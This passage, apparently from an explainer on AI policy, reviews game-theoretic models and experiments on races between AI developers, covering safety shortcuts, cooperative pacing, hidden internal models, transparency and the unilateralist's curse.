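Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because they narrow the lead. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. With *n* teams, the gap between the best two averages μ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the range for two teams and a sixth for five. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners, which makes the race safer.

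They also compared teams that know everyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know no one's, not even their own. They thought the last case was fairly realistic in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. The table shows the chance of disaster in two examples, calculated with their formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams (μ = 1, *e* = 0.8) | Five teams (μ = 1, *e* = 0.8) | Two teams (μ = 2, *e* = 1) | Five teams (μ = 2, *e* = 1) |
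|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 38% | 75% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 63% | 80% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 59% | 79% | 42% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row, but it can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

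In every case, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. Such a team can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, whereas a team that knows it is level with a rival can be sure it would. Armstrong and colleagues state more generally in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other, but their formulas support only part of that claim. In the first example, teams that know everyone's capability run slightly less risk than teams that know only their own.

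Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, questioned the assumption that even the smallest lead decides the race. In their two-team version of the model, luck also matters, so a slightly better team may still lose. Teams that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners. If a small lead is nearly decisive, the added danger in close races outweighs the added safety in uneven ones, as in the original model. If it is less decisive, it is often safer for the teams to know each other's capabilities. The finding about information is therefore a poor guide to policy unless policymakers know how decisive a small lead in AI would be.

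Emery and colleagues modeled a race in which the loser's technology could also cause a disaster. This made the race more dangerous because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which cut more corners, and because each team can leave some of the work of preventing a disaster to the other. Such a race seems closer to the position of AI companies, several of which would have powerful models at about the same time.

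### Eighteen months against sixty-nine

Unlike these two models, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how many more months three labs would take to get through a "takeoff period" if they all had to follow the same rule. This period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power to making its AI more capable and 5 per cent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. The risk of catastrophe at any given time rises with the AI's capability and with the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. Going slower gives a lab more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also spends longer at each level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Finishing early improves a lab's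 chance of winning a commercial prize. A year's lead over two rivals who are tied would raise that chance from one third to 55 per cent.

The common rule sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximizes their combined value. The labs would choose this rule jointly, but it may not be best for society because it leaves out what everyone else might gain from AI or lose in a catastrophe.

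| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
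| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

To explain the gap, Gan calculated how large a cut in total hazard the labs would need in return for one more month of delay. (When hazard is small, it is close to the probability of catastrophe.) Acting together, they would need a cut of only 0.25 per cent, to make up for getting their money a month later. A lab acting alone has the same loss and loses another 2.5 per cent because the delay reduces its chance at the prize, for a total of 2.75 per cent. But it counts only a third of the hazard that its own research creates, so the delay would have to remove three times as much, about 8.3 per cent, to be worthwhile. The labs would therefore jointly accept a month of delay that cut the hazard by 3 per cent, even though each would refuse it if acting alone.

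The hazard externality therefore multiplies the attraction of the prize, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes to the difference in the chance of catastrophe between racing and the common rule. If Gan first stops speed from affecting who wins the prize, that change accounts for 91 per cent of the difference. If each lab already counts all the hazard it creates, the same change accounts for only 39 per cent. The average is 65 per cent. These figures assume that racing carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. When Gan assumes a 25 per cent chance, the shares fall to 69 per cent and 20 per cent, and the average falls to 44 per cent.

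One lab's restraint achieves little in this model. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level set by the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. Because they still create hazard, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 per cent, and this reduction is 27 per cent of what the common rule would achieve. The careful lab finishes years after its rivals and has almost no chance of winning the prize.

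Requiring more safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, but the labs offset part of the reduction by going faster. If they must all spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety, they raise capability research to the remaining 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 per cent, whereas the same safety spending under a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4 per cent. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but no speed limit, will not slow the race.

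In principle, publishing everything would work much better. If every lab immediately shared its capability findings, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the hazard its own research added. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it. In practice, as Gan points out, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read the findings too.

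### How far to trust the numbers

The model's figures describe a scenario and do not measure any real lab. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which arrived at them by judgement. Gan then assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest for the prize so that they would choose that share. The 18 months is therefore an input, and only the 69 months is a result of the model. The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain the assumed speed, but not whether it is that strong in reality.

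For some inputs, the model has no solution that fits. If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes it an equilibrium to put half the computing power into capability research, because each month is so dangerous that a lab can reduce its risk by getting through the period faster. When Gan instead leaves the contest as strong as before, the labs put all the computing power they can into capability research, and the race goes even faster. The fit also fails if a pause for safety research achieves much less than the model assumes, or if most of the danger comes from having powerful AI rather than from training it.

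It fails again if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, because impatience and the hazard externality are then enough to push the labs past the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median probabilities of 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed, which would presumably be more dangerous. But if managers believe the chance at full speed is 10 per cent, they have reason to race in this model even if being first wins them nothing extra.

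The labs in the model also choose one research share for the whole period, so none can respond when a rival speeds up or slows down. This may matter a lot, since Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found in another model that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing.

### Racing for something with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also found that more competitors make the race more dangerous. In its model, firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The firms share a fixed pool of resources, and each divides its part between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and disaster becomes more likely.

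When more than a certain number of firms are competing, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Suppose, for example, that five firms are racing and that whoever wins has a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Every firm loses 1 in a catastrophe, while a success is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others. Achieving AGI is then worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to the winner. A firm that drops out while the others continue still faces the catastrophe, so its expected loss is 0.6. Staying in gives it a one in five chance of winning, which reduces its expected loss to 0.52. Every firm therefore stays in, although all of them would prefer that no one built AGI, which would leave each with 0.

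Competition would explain how a company's leaders can sincerely warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it. They may want a rule that slows everyone but see nothing to gain by slowing down alone. Leaders who ask for regulation may also be insincere, since a company might want rules that keep out new competitors.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can lower the risk because firms spend some of them on safety. A government that restricts computing power in a market with few developers might therefore increase the risk, but above a critical number of firms the effect reverses.

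The model described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* is more hopeful than Gan's about what one firm can do. It implies that if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were somewhat smaller than Gan assumed, rivals would speed up when one lab slowed down slightly. Neither model shows which reaction to expect from real companies, because no one has measured how much those companies value being first.

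### People in a race

In the models so far, everyone calculates perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a race between real people, run in July 2026. The researchers recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company competing with another to develop a technology.

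In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in each round, with 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, or the players shared them if they were tied.

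Only the winner, or both players if they tied, then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. The risk rose with the proportion of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60. Players' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

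The rules may help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. A player could win the race with one more Unsafe choice than the rival. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a single Unsafe choice against a rival who always played Safe would win 100 units with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. In the group with a maximum of 10 per cent, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each, slightly more than the 59 they could expect if both always chose Safe.

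In further analyses, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, which was the most consistent result. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind and less when they were ahead. This tendency gave the study its title, but the evidence for it is weaker. In the full analysis, the effect of being ahead after both players had chosen Safe was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when Fernández Domingos and Han left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

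The experiment is still a useful complement to the models because an Unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it. Participants often chose Unsafe even at the highest level of risk, so a prize for coming first can lead people to take large risks with their own earnings. The experiment did not test how they would behave if the setback also affected others.

### Language models in the same race

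*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the two-player race with seven language models in place of people. The two researchers behind the human study also co-wrote it. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. Individual people varied widely, while most of the models each kept to a narrow pattern.

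An opponent's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on how far ahead or behind it was, and two Gemini models' choices depended more on the level of risk.

Pham and colleagues extended the race to three to five players, and the effect of falling behind was again mixed. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. When its instructions described an executive with a strong taste for risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when leading. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe in about 85 per cent of rounds regardless of its position. Adding players did not consistently make the models more or less cautious.

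A model can choose a move without understanding the game, so Pham and colleagues gave comprehension tests to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the state of the race from earlier moves only 37 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 per cent of the time. Choices also changed when the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with letters. These results are a poor guide to how companies behave or how an AI agent would run one, but they are evidence against assuming that every competitor responds to a race in the same way.

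### Whether customers reward safety

Competition often makes products safer. A carmaker whose brakes fail will lose customers, and so will an AI developer whose model leaks confidential files or invents legal precedents. If buyers prefer the safer product, a developer that neglects safety should fall behind, whereas the race models predict that it will get ahead.

The models leave out some effects of selling AI to customers. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that precautions only slow a team down, but some also make AI more useful, since a system that reliably does what its user asked is both safer and easier to sell. In Gan's model, the labs serve customers, but the revenue doesn't count towards their payoffs. If revenue counted, the labs might keep more computing power for customers and less for research, or they might race harder because customers want the best AI system. Gan accepts that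 including revenue could change the result.

But customers reward safety mainly when it protects them. Car buyers, for example, have a stronger reason to pay for brakes than for cleaner exhaust, which mostly benefits other people. Similarly, a buyer may value an AI model more the better it is at finding flaws in secure software, while the danger falls on whoever owns the software. That owner may never have dealt with the developer and can't pressure it by refusing to buy.

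Companies use their most advanced models internally before they sell them. Customers also can't judge the risks a developer takes at that stage, because they don't see them, and the developer can still sell a dependable product later.

A catastrophe would harm customers along with everyone else, but that risk does little to change what they buy. A customer who leaves the fastest developer for a more careful one gets a worse product and remains in almost the same danger, because the fastest developer still has its other customers. Much like the careful lab in Gan's model, a buyer who shows restraint bears the whole loss from it but gets only a small part of the benefit.

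## When rivals can hold back without anyone to enforce it

Customers are unlikely to slow the race, so any restraint would have to come from the developers. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so." Amodei agreed that a joint pause would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange.

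An agreement needs no outside enforcer if each developer does better by keeping it. This can happen when the danger is large enough that breaking the agreement is not worth the risk, or when rivals would respond in a way that removes the gain.

### The threat to race again

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer gets 3 if both pace, 1 if both race, and 4 if it races while its rival paces. Both race because they choose only once. Suppose instead that they choose every round, see each other's past choices, and value a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. Each can then follow a grim trigger strategy, pacing until either one races and racing forever after that.

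A developer that keeps pacing gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. One that races instead gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Pacing is at least as good whenever δ is one third or more. The threat to race in response is credible because a developer whose rival is racing does best by racing too.

The threat of punishment deters racing more when racing is dangerous. If every round with any racing in it has a 50 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe that wipes out all later payoffs, a developer that breaks away can expect less from future rounds, so pacing needs a δ of only about 0.28. People may punish racing without making this calculation, since participants in the online race experiment tended to respond to an Unsafe choice with one of their own.

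Shared danger can give rivals a reason to hold back even if they face the choice only once. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes two players who must each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then does the same. Starting is worth 1 to the player who starts, but causes expected damage to both.

If two processes do twice the damage of one, the outcome depends on how much damage each does. At 0.25, both players start and are better off for it. At 0.75, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 1.5, neither starts, because each player's own process would do that player more harm than good.

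But perhaps such processes either always end in disaster or never do, and no one knows which. A second process then adds no danger to the first. With expected damage of 1.5, each player gets 0 if neither starts and −0.5 if both do, while a player that holds back alone gets −1.5. This is an assurance game, in which both holding back and both starting are stable, because neither player gains by switching alone. Conitzer compares it to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Either tenant's candles could burn down the whole house, so a tenant whose neighbour lights candles may as well light some too. He thinks the tenants would most plausibly both come to light candles out of habit, having grown used to them when candles were small.

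### Two developers that choose their speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who face a shared danger and interact repeatedly. Each can change its development speed at any time. Capability is safe up to a threshold, which rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. When the more capable developer is above the threshold, a disaster can permanently end both developers' profits.

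| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | A developer's speed, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) | Chosen by the developer |
| *A* | A developer's capability, the sum of its past progress | Results from *a* |
| *X* | The safety threshold | Rises at speed *g* |
| *g* | The speed of safety progress, between 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| *D* | The higher of the two capabilities minus *X* | Results from *A* and *X* |
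| λ | The hazard, or rate at which disaster strikes when *D* is above 0 | Varies |
| α | How strongly a developer's own capability raises its profit | 2 |
| β | How strongly its rival's capability lowers its profit | 1 |
| *r* | The discount rate, which measures impatience | 3 |

Before a disaster, a developer earns profit at a rate of e^(α*A* − β*A*′), where *A* is its own capability and *A*′ is its rival's. A constant hazard of 0.7 gives about a 50 per cent chance of disaster within one unit of time. The hazard may rise as capability gets further above the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual hazard.

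Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, so that capability stays at the threshold and there is no risk. If both developers race, each one's profit grows at a rate of α − β, which is 1 in the example. If both pace, it grows at *g*(α − β), or 0.5. Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5 to the growth rate. A hazard lowers the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would, so racing together is better for both developers if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff of 0.5.

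The upper cutoff comes from the case where a developer leads a rival that will race whatever happens. By slowing to *g*, the leader avoids the hazard while its lead lasts, but it gives up (1 − *g*)α = 1.0 of growth, and the rival does not slow down in return. Slowing is worthwhile only if the effective hazard is above 1.0.

The table gives the value of each course, per unit of initial profit rate, for a developer that starts at the threshold. In the fourth column, the developer's lead is so large that its rival never catches up.

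| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Pace alone with a lasting lead | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Only racing |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Only pacing |

### What happens on each side of the cutoffs

Below the lower cutoff, a developer can secure the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does, so pacing cannot last. Both developers prefer racing together to pacing together, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, but everyone else may be worse off when they race. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs a developer only its lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also took losses to society into account. Even perfect cooperation between developers could therefore leave the public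 with more risk than it would accept.

Between the cutoffs, both developers prefer pacing, but racing is also an equilibrium. Either a grim trigger or a more forgiving rule can sustain pacing here. Under the forgiving rule, a developer that is behind races until it catches up, a developer that is ahead slows down or waits if capability is close enough to the threshold, and developers that are level pace together. A developer cannot gain by breaking away, because its rival sees this and matches its speed at once, so it never builds a lead. Unlike the grim trigger, this rule also works above the upper cutoff, and restraint can resume after a lapse.

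*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion, that the only equilibrium is for everyone to accelerate. It argues that fear of falling behind makes the race worse, because that loss seems immediate and certain while catastrophe seems distant and merely possible. Developers who think this way do have reason to race in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where impatience lowers the effective hazard if danger grows over the course of a race. But that model includes both competition and a shared danger and still allows pacing over a wide range, so those two conditions do not by themselves rule out restraint.

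Above the upper cutoff, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would slow down even if its rival never did. The threat to race forever is then no longer credible, but the developers don't need it to hold back. This restraint depends on a breakaway being bad for whoever attempts it. In a model of two states, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) found that a secret advance could still be tempting when racing was so dangerous that the other side would rather keep waiting than respond. No amount of monitoring could then deter the advance.

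Restraint also has to begin early enough, because capability already above the safe threshold stays dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.7, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that two equally advanced developers will wait only if safety can catch up within about 0.07 units of time, and will otherwise race. Raising the hazard to 1.2 extends that limit to about 0.19 units, so developers who have gone far past what is safe may still race even when the technology is very dangerous.

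Faster safety progress reduces what developers lose by pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.3 becomes enough to make pacing possible. But faster progress does not determine which equilibrium the developers will choose. When hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close *g* comes to 1.

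Fudenberg and Koh show that when two developers are very patient (*r* + λ is below α), both can do better by taking turns than by pacing. One races while the other waits. This arrangement is cooperative and self-enforcing, but it pushes capability above the threshold and exposes everyone to a danger that pacing would avoid.

### Slowing down first

A developer that wants to move from racing to pacing may have to slow down before it knows how its rival will respond. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, between the two cutoffs. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival has 0.10. If the leader slows to a speed of 0.5 while the rival goes at full speed, the rival catches up in 0.2 units of time.

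Suppose the rival then keeps racing and the former leader joins it. The former leader has had a short period of safety but lost its lead, and its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Slowing down alone against a committed racer is therefore a mistake in this case, though it lowers the payoff by only about 1.5 per cent.

If the rival is willing to pace once it has caught up, the formulas give the leader about 0.370, which is 7 per cent more than racing. The possible gain is nearly five times the possible loss. On these numbers, a leader should try slowing down if it thinks there is more than about a 17 per cent chance that its rival will reciprocate. The case for slowing down first is therefore stronger than it looks when the rival is assumed to be a committed racer, but only for a developer that has a lead and can return to full speed at once.

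### Hidden models

The analysis so far assumes that each developer can always see its rival's capability. In reality, a company can use a new model internally for months before outsiders learn what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until the developer deploys the capability, rivals can't see it and it doesn't affect profits or risk.

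A developer that secretly races while its rival paces pulls ahead at a rate of 1 − *g*. If the rival takes time *L* to find out, the lead by then is *L*(1 − *g*). The rival can then race too, but it can never close the gap because both have the same top speed. A longer lag therefore gives the developer a larger permanent advantage.

Let *B*(*L*) be the value of breaking away. With a constant hazard λ, it is

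*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−*kL*))/*k* + e^(−*kL*)/(*r* − α + β + λ),

where *k* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ. The first term is the profit earned while the rival still paces, and the second is the profit after the rival starts racing. Pacing is worth 0.4 in the example. The longest tolerable lag, *L*\*, is the one at which *B*(*L*\*) also equals 0.4. At any longer lag, secret racing pays better and pacing breaks down.

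For a hazard of 0.7, *k* is 2.2 and the denominator of the second term is 2.7, which gives an *L*\* of about 0.20 units of time. The same calculation gives 0.09 for a hazard of 0.6, 0.35 for 0.8 and 0.61 for 0.9. From 1.0 upwards, developers can sustain pacing at any lag, because a secret lead is no longer worth the danger. Secrecy therefore undermines restraint most when the danger is only just large enough to support it.

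These lags do not translate into months. With a discount rate of 3, a developer values profit 0.2 units away 45 per cent less than profit now, so a unit is a long time for the developer. No one has measured the hazard or the effect of capability on profit for real companies, so no one can say whether a six-month lag is too long.

The assumption that internal models have no effect before deployment also matters. Anthropic's internal tools have reportedly sped up research. A hidden model that did this would let a developer build a larger lead in the same time, and it could be dangerous before anyone outside knew about it. But employees talk and change jobs, so a rival may notice a breakaway before deployment.

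Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through outside evaluators who work inside the company. A developer that does this can no longer pull ahead in secret, but its rival has less reason to fear it.

### Whether the rival would stop

Besides seeing a rival's behaviour quickly, a developer needs to believe that the rival will respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin*, separates these two conditions. Its two firms advance at full speed until they stop permanently. Danger comes only from pushing the frontier further, so it ends once both have stopped.

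The race between two firms has a limit if each can see immediately when the other stops and both know that both are rational. At some level of capability, neither firm would gain by continuing alone if both had reached that level and the other stopped. A firm that stops there can therefore count on its rival to do the same. This limit is at least as high as the level at which a monopolist would stop.

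That reasoning can fail if firms take long enough to see that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops still faces the risks of the race until its rival responds, and it may expect this to take so long that stopping is not worthwhile. Racing until disaster then becomes an equilibrium. If firms find out sooner, every equilibrium eventually leads both to stop, but each would like the other to stop first, so they may go somewhat past the limit.

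Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival is a type that never stops. In the case they examine, each firm would want to stop immediately if the other did. With little trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

When trust between rivals is moderate, more transparency can make them less likely to stop. A firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped has good reason to wait for confirmation before stopping, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still. This result depends partly on stopping being permanent. A developer that can resume at any time, as in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, risks less by stopping first.

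Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, identify another way openness can backfire. As in the race models described earlier, rivals that learned they were nearly level had more reason to cut corners. Races were also usually more dangerous when a small lead nearly decided the winner.

This finding is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness because the two models concern different information. Emery-Xu and colleagues study what a state does when it learns how strong its rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh study whether a developer can notice a rival speeding up soon enough to respond. An inspector who confirmed only that a company had kept to an agreed pace would show rivals that it had not sped up, while revealing less about its strength. But pacing also lets followers catch up, so if restraint fails after a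 long period of pacing, the developers will begin the new race nearly level, which is dangerous when small leads decide the outcome.

### One danger, two estimates

The two developers in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* agree on the hazard. Suppose instead that one puts it at 0.3 and the other at 1.2, and that each knows the other's view. Both start at the safety threshold, and the other numbers are the same as before.

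The less worried developer values both racing at 0.435 and both pacing at 0.400, so it races. The more worried one values both racing at only 0.313 and would much rather both pace. But the danger depends only on the more capable developer, which would be the rival if the worried developer slowed down alone. The worried developer would lose profit without reducing the danger, so it races too.

If the worried developer starts with a lead of 0.1, it can pace for 0.2 units of time while its rival catches up, and then race. By its own estimate, pacing first raises its payoff slightly, from 0.313 to 0.322. Repeated interaction therefore does not remove the problem from the simple games, where one developer's low estimate of the danger was enough to make both race.

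The two developers do not have to agree completely about the hazard. Both could pace if the less worried one came to think it was 0.6, even if the other still believed it was 1.2, provided that neither could hide its progress for more than about 0.09 units of time. Evidence that persuades the least worried developer is therefore more useful than evidence that further alarms one that already wants to slow down.

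Such evidence may be hard to agree on. At an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. Everyone in the group was sceptical of it, yet their conditions ranged from fixing security flaws in software to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Conitzer thinks they differed because they were imagining different outcomes. Developers with money at stake would presumably find it even harder to agree.

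Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible can also encourage restraint. In a model of two states, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that moderate doubt makes a pause rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither state can be sure there is anything to win. A developer's confidence that it can build the technology may therefore matter as much as its view of the danger.

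### More rivals and uncertain safety

In *Racing to Ruin*, the argument for a limit to the race extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows that the rest will see it, and the last firm still racing prefers to stop as well. But this depends on every firm behaving as expected, which is harder to count on when there are more of them. If a developer has four rivals and gives each an independent 90 per cent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all four are willing is only about 66 per cent.

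New entrants could also make pacing less attractive to existing developers. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a developer that is behind can never catch a leader that races, because both have the same top speed, but it will catch one that paces. If the same held for newcomers, pacing would let them catch up and take some of the profits. Existing developers would then choose to pace only if the hazard were higher. Very high entry costs or a shortage of the chips that newcomers need would reduce this effect.

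Safety is also much easier to observe in the model than in reality. Both developers know exactly where the threshold is and how fast it rises, and neither can change that speed. With a hazard of 0.7, they can pace if *g* is 0.5. If *g* is 0.2, the cutoffs rise to 0.8 and 1.6, and racing is the only outcome. When safety progress is slow, the developers lose so much by waiting that they are no longer willing to do it, even though slow progress might seem a good reason to wait.

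Real developers have no agreed measure of *X*. A developer that overestimates *X* could pass the true threshold while believing it was still pacing, and a rival with a stricter measure would see this as a breakaway. Under a grim trigger, that single misunderstanding would start a permanent race, even though both developers wanted to avoid one.

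## When one actor is enough to decide for everyone

A developer that misjudges what is safe can start a race by accident, but only if its rivals respond. Other acts affect everyone even if no one responds. If several actors can each carry out such an act alone, it happens as soon as one of them thinks it is a good idea. If the act is irreversible, the others have to live with the result.

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, which had almost no wild ones. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin's rabbits as an example of the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning actors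 judge separately whether to do something that any of them could do alone, the most optimistic one decides, so the group acts too often.

### The highest estimate decides

Suppose an act would do more harm than good, and each actor has a probability *p* of wrongly concluding that it would do more good. Each actor then holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If *N* actors judge independently, they all hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one acts is

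*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 10 per cent, the chance is 10 per cent with one actor, 41 per cent with five and 65 per cent with ten.

None of these actors has to be reckless or biased. In the model, each actor's estimate is the true value of the act plus a random error that is as likely to be negative as positive. The average estimate is therefore a good guide, but the highest one determines what happens, and it tends to exceed the true value by more when there are more actors. Auctions have a similar problem called the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and overpay.

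The size of the harm also matters. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value of the act is −1, each actor has a 16 per cent chance of approving it, and the chance that at least one of five approves it is 58 per cent. If the true value is −2, these chances fall to about 2 and 11 per cent. The curse is therefore worst when an act's harm is small compared with people's uncertainty about it.

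The formula assumes that the actors make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed safety test and always reached the same verdict, the chance that at least one of ten would go ahead would be 10 per cent, the same as for a single actor. AI developers are somewhere in between, because they read much of the same research but test their own models and hold different views. For five developers with a *p* of 10 per cent, the chance that at least one goes ahead would lie between 10 and 41 per cent.

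The unilateralist's curse can resemble racing, since in both cases someone does what most of the others would rather prevent. But a racing developer goes ahead because it would gain by being first, while in the model of the curse all the actors want what is best for everyone and no one gains by going first. Removing the reward for winning would therefore slow the labs in Gan's model but would not prevent the curse.

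Real companies can misjudge whether an act is harmful and can also be swayed by self-interest. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, treats self-interest as a separate reason for getting such a decision wrong. If the hope of profit raised each of five developers' chance of approving a harmful act from 10 to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one went ahead would rise from 41 to 67 per cent.

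The same arithmetic makes joint restraint fragile. If six developers each independently hold back with a probability of 90 per cent, all six do so only 53 per cent of the time. For a 90 per cent chance that all six hold back, each would have to be more than 98 per cent reliable. Restraint also has to last, because a developer that holds back now can change its mind next month, and one irreversible act is enough to decide the outcome for everyone.

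### Publishing a model's weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights decides for everyone because, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out, no one can withdraw all the copies. A developer can still withdraw a closed model, because people can use it only through the developer. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop non-Americans from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company took both models offline, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*.

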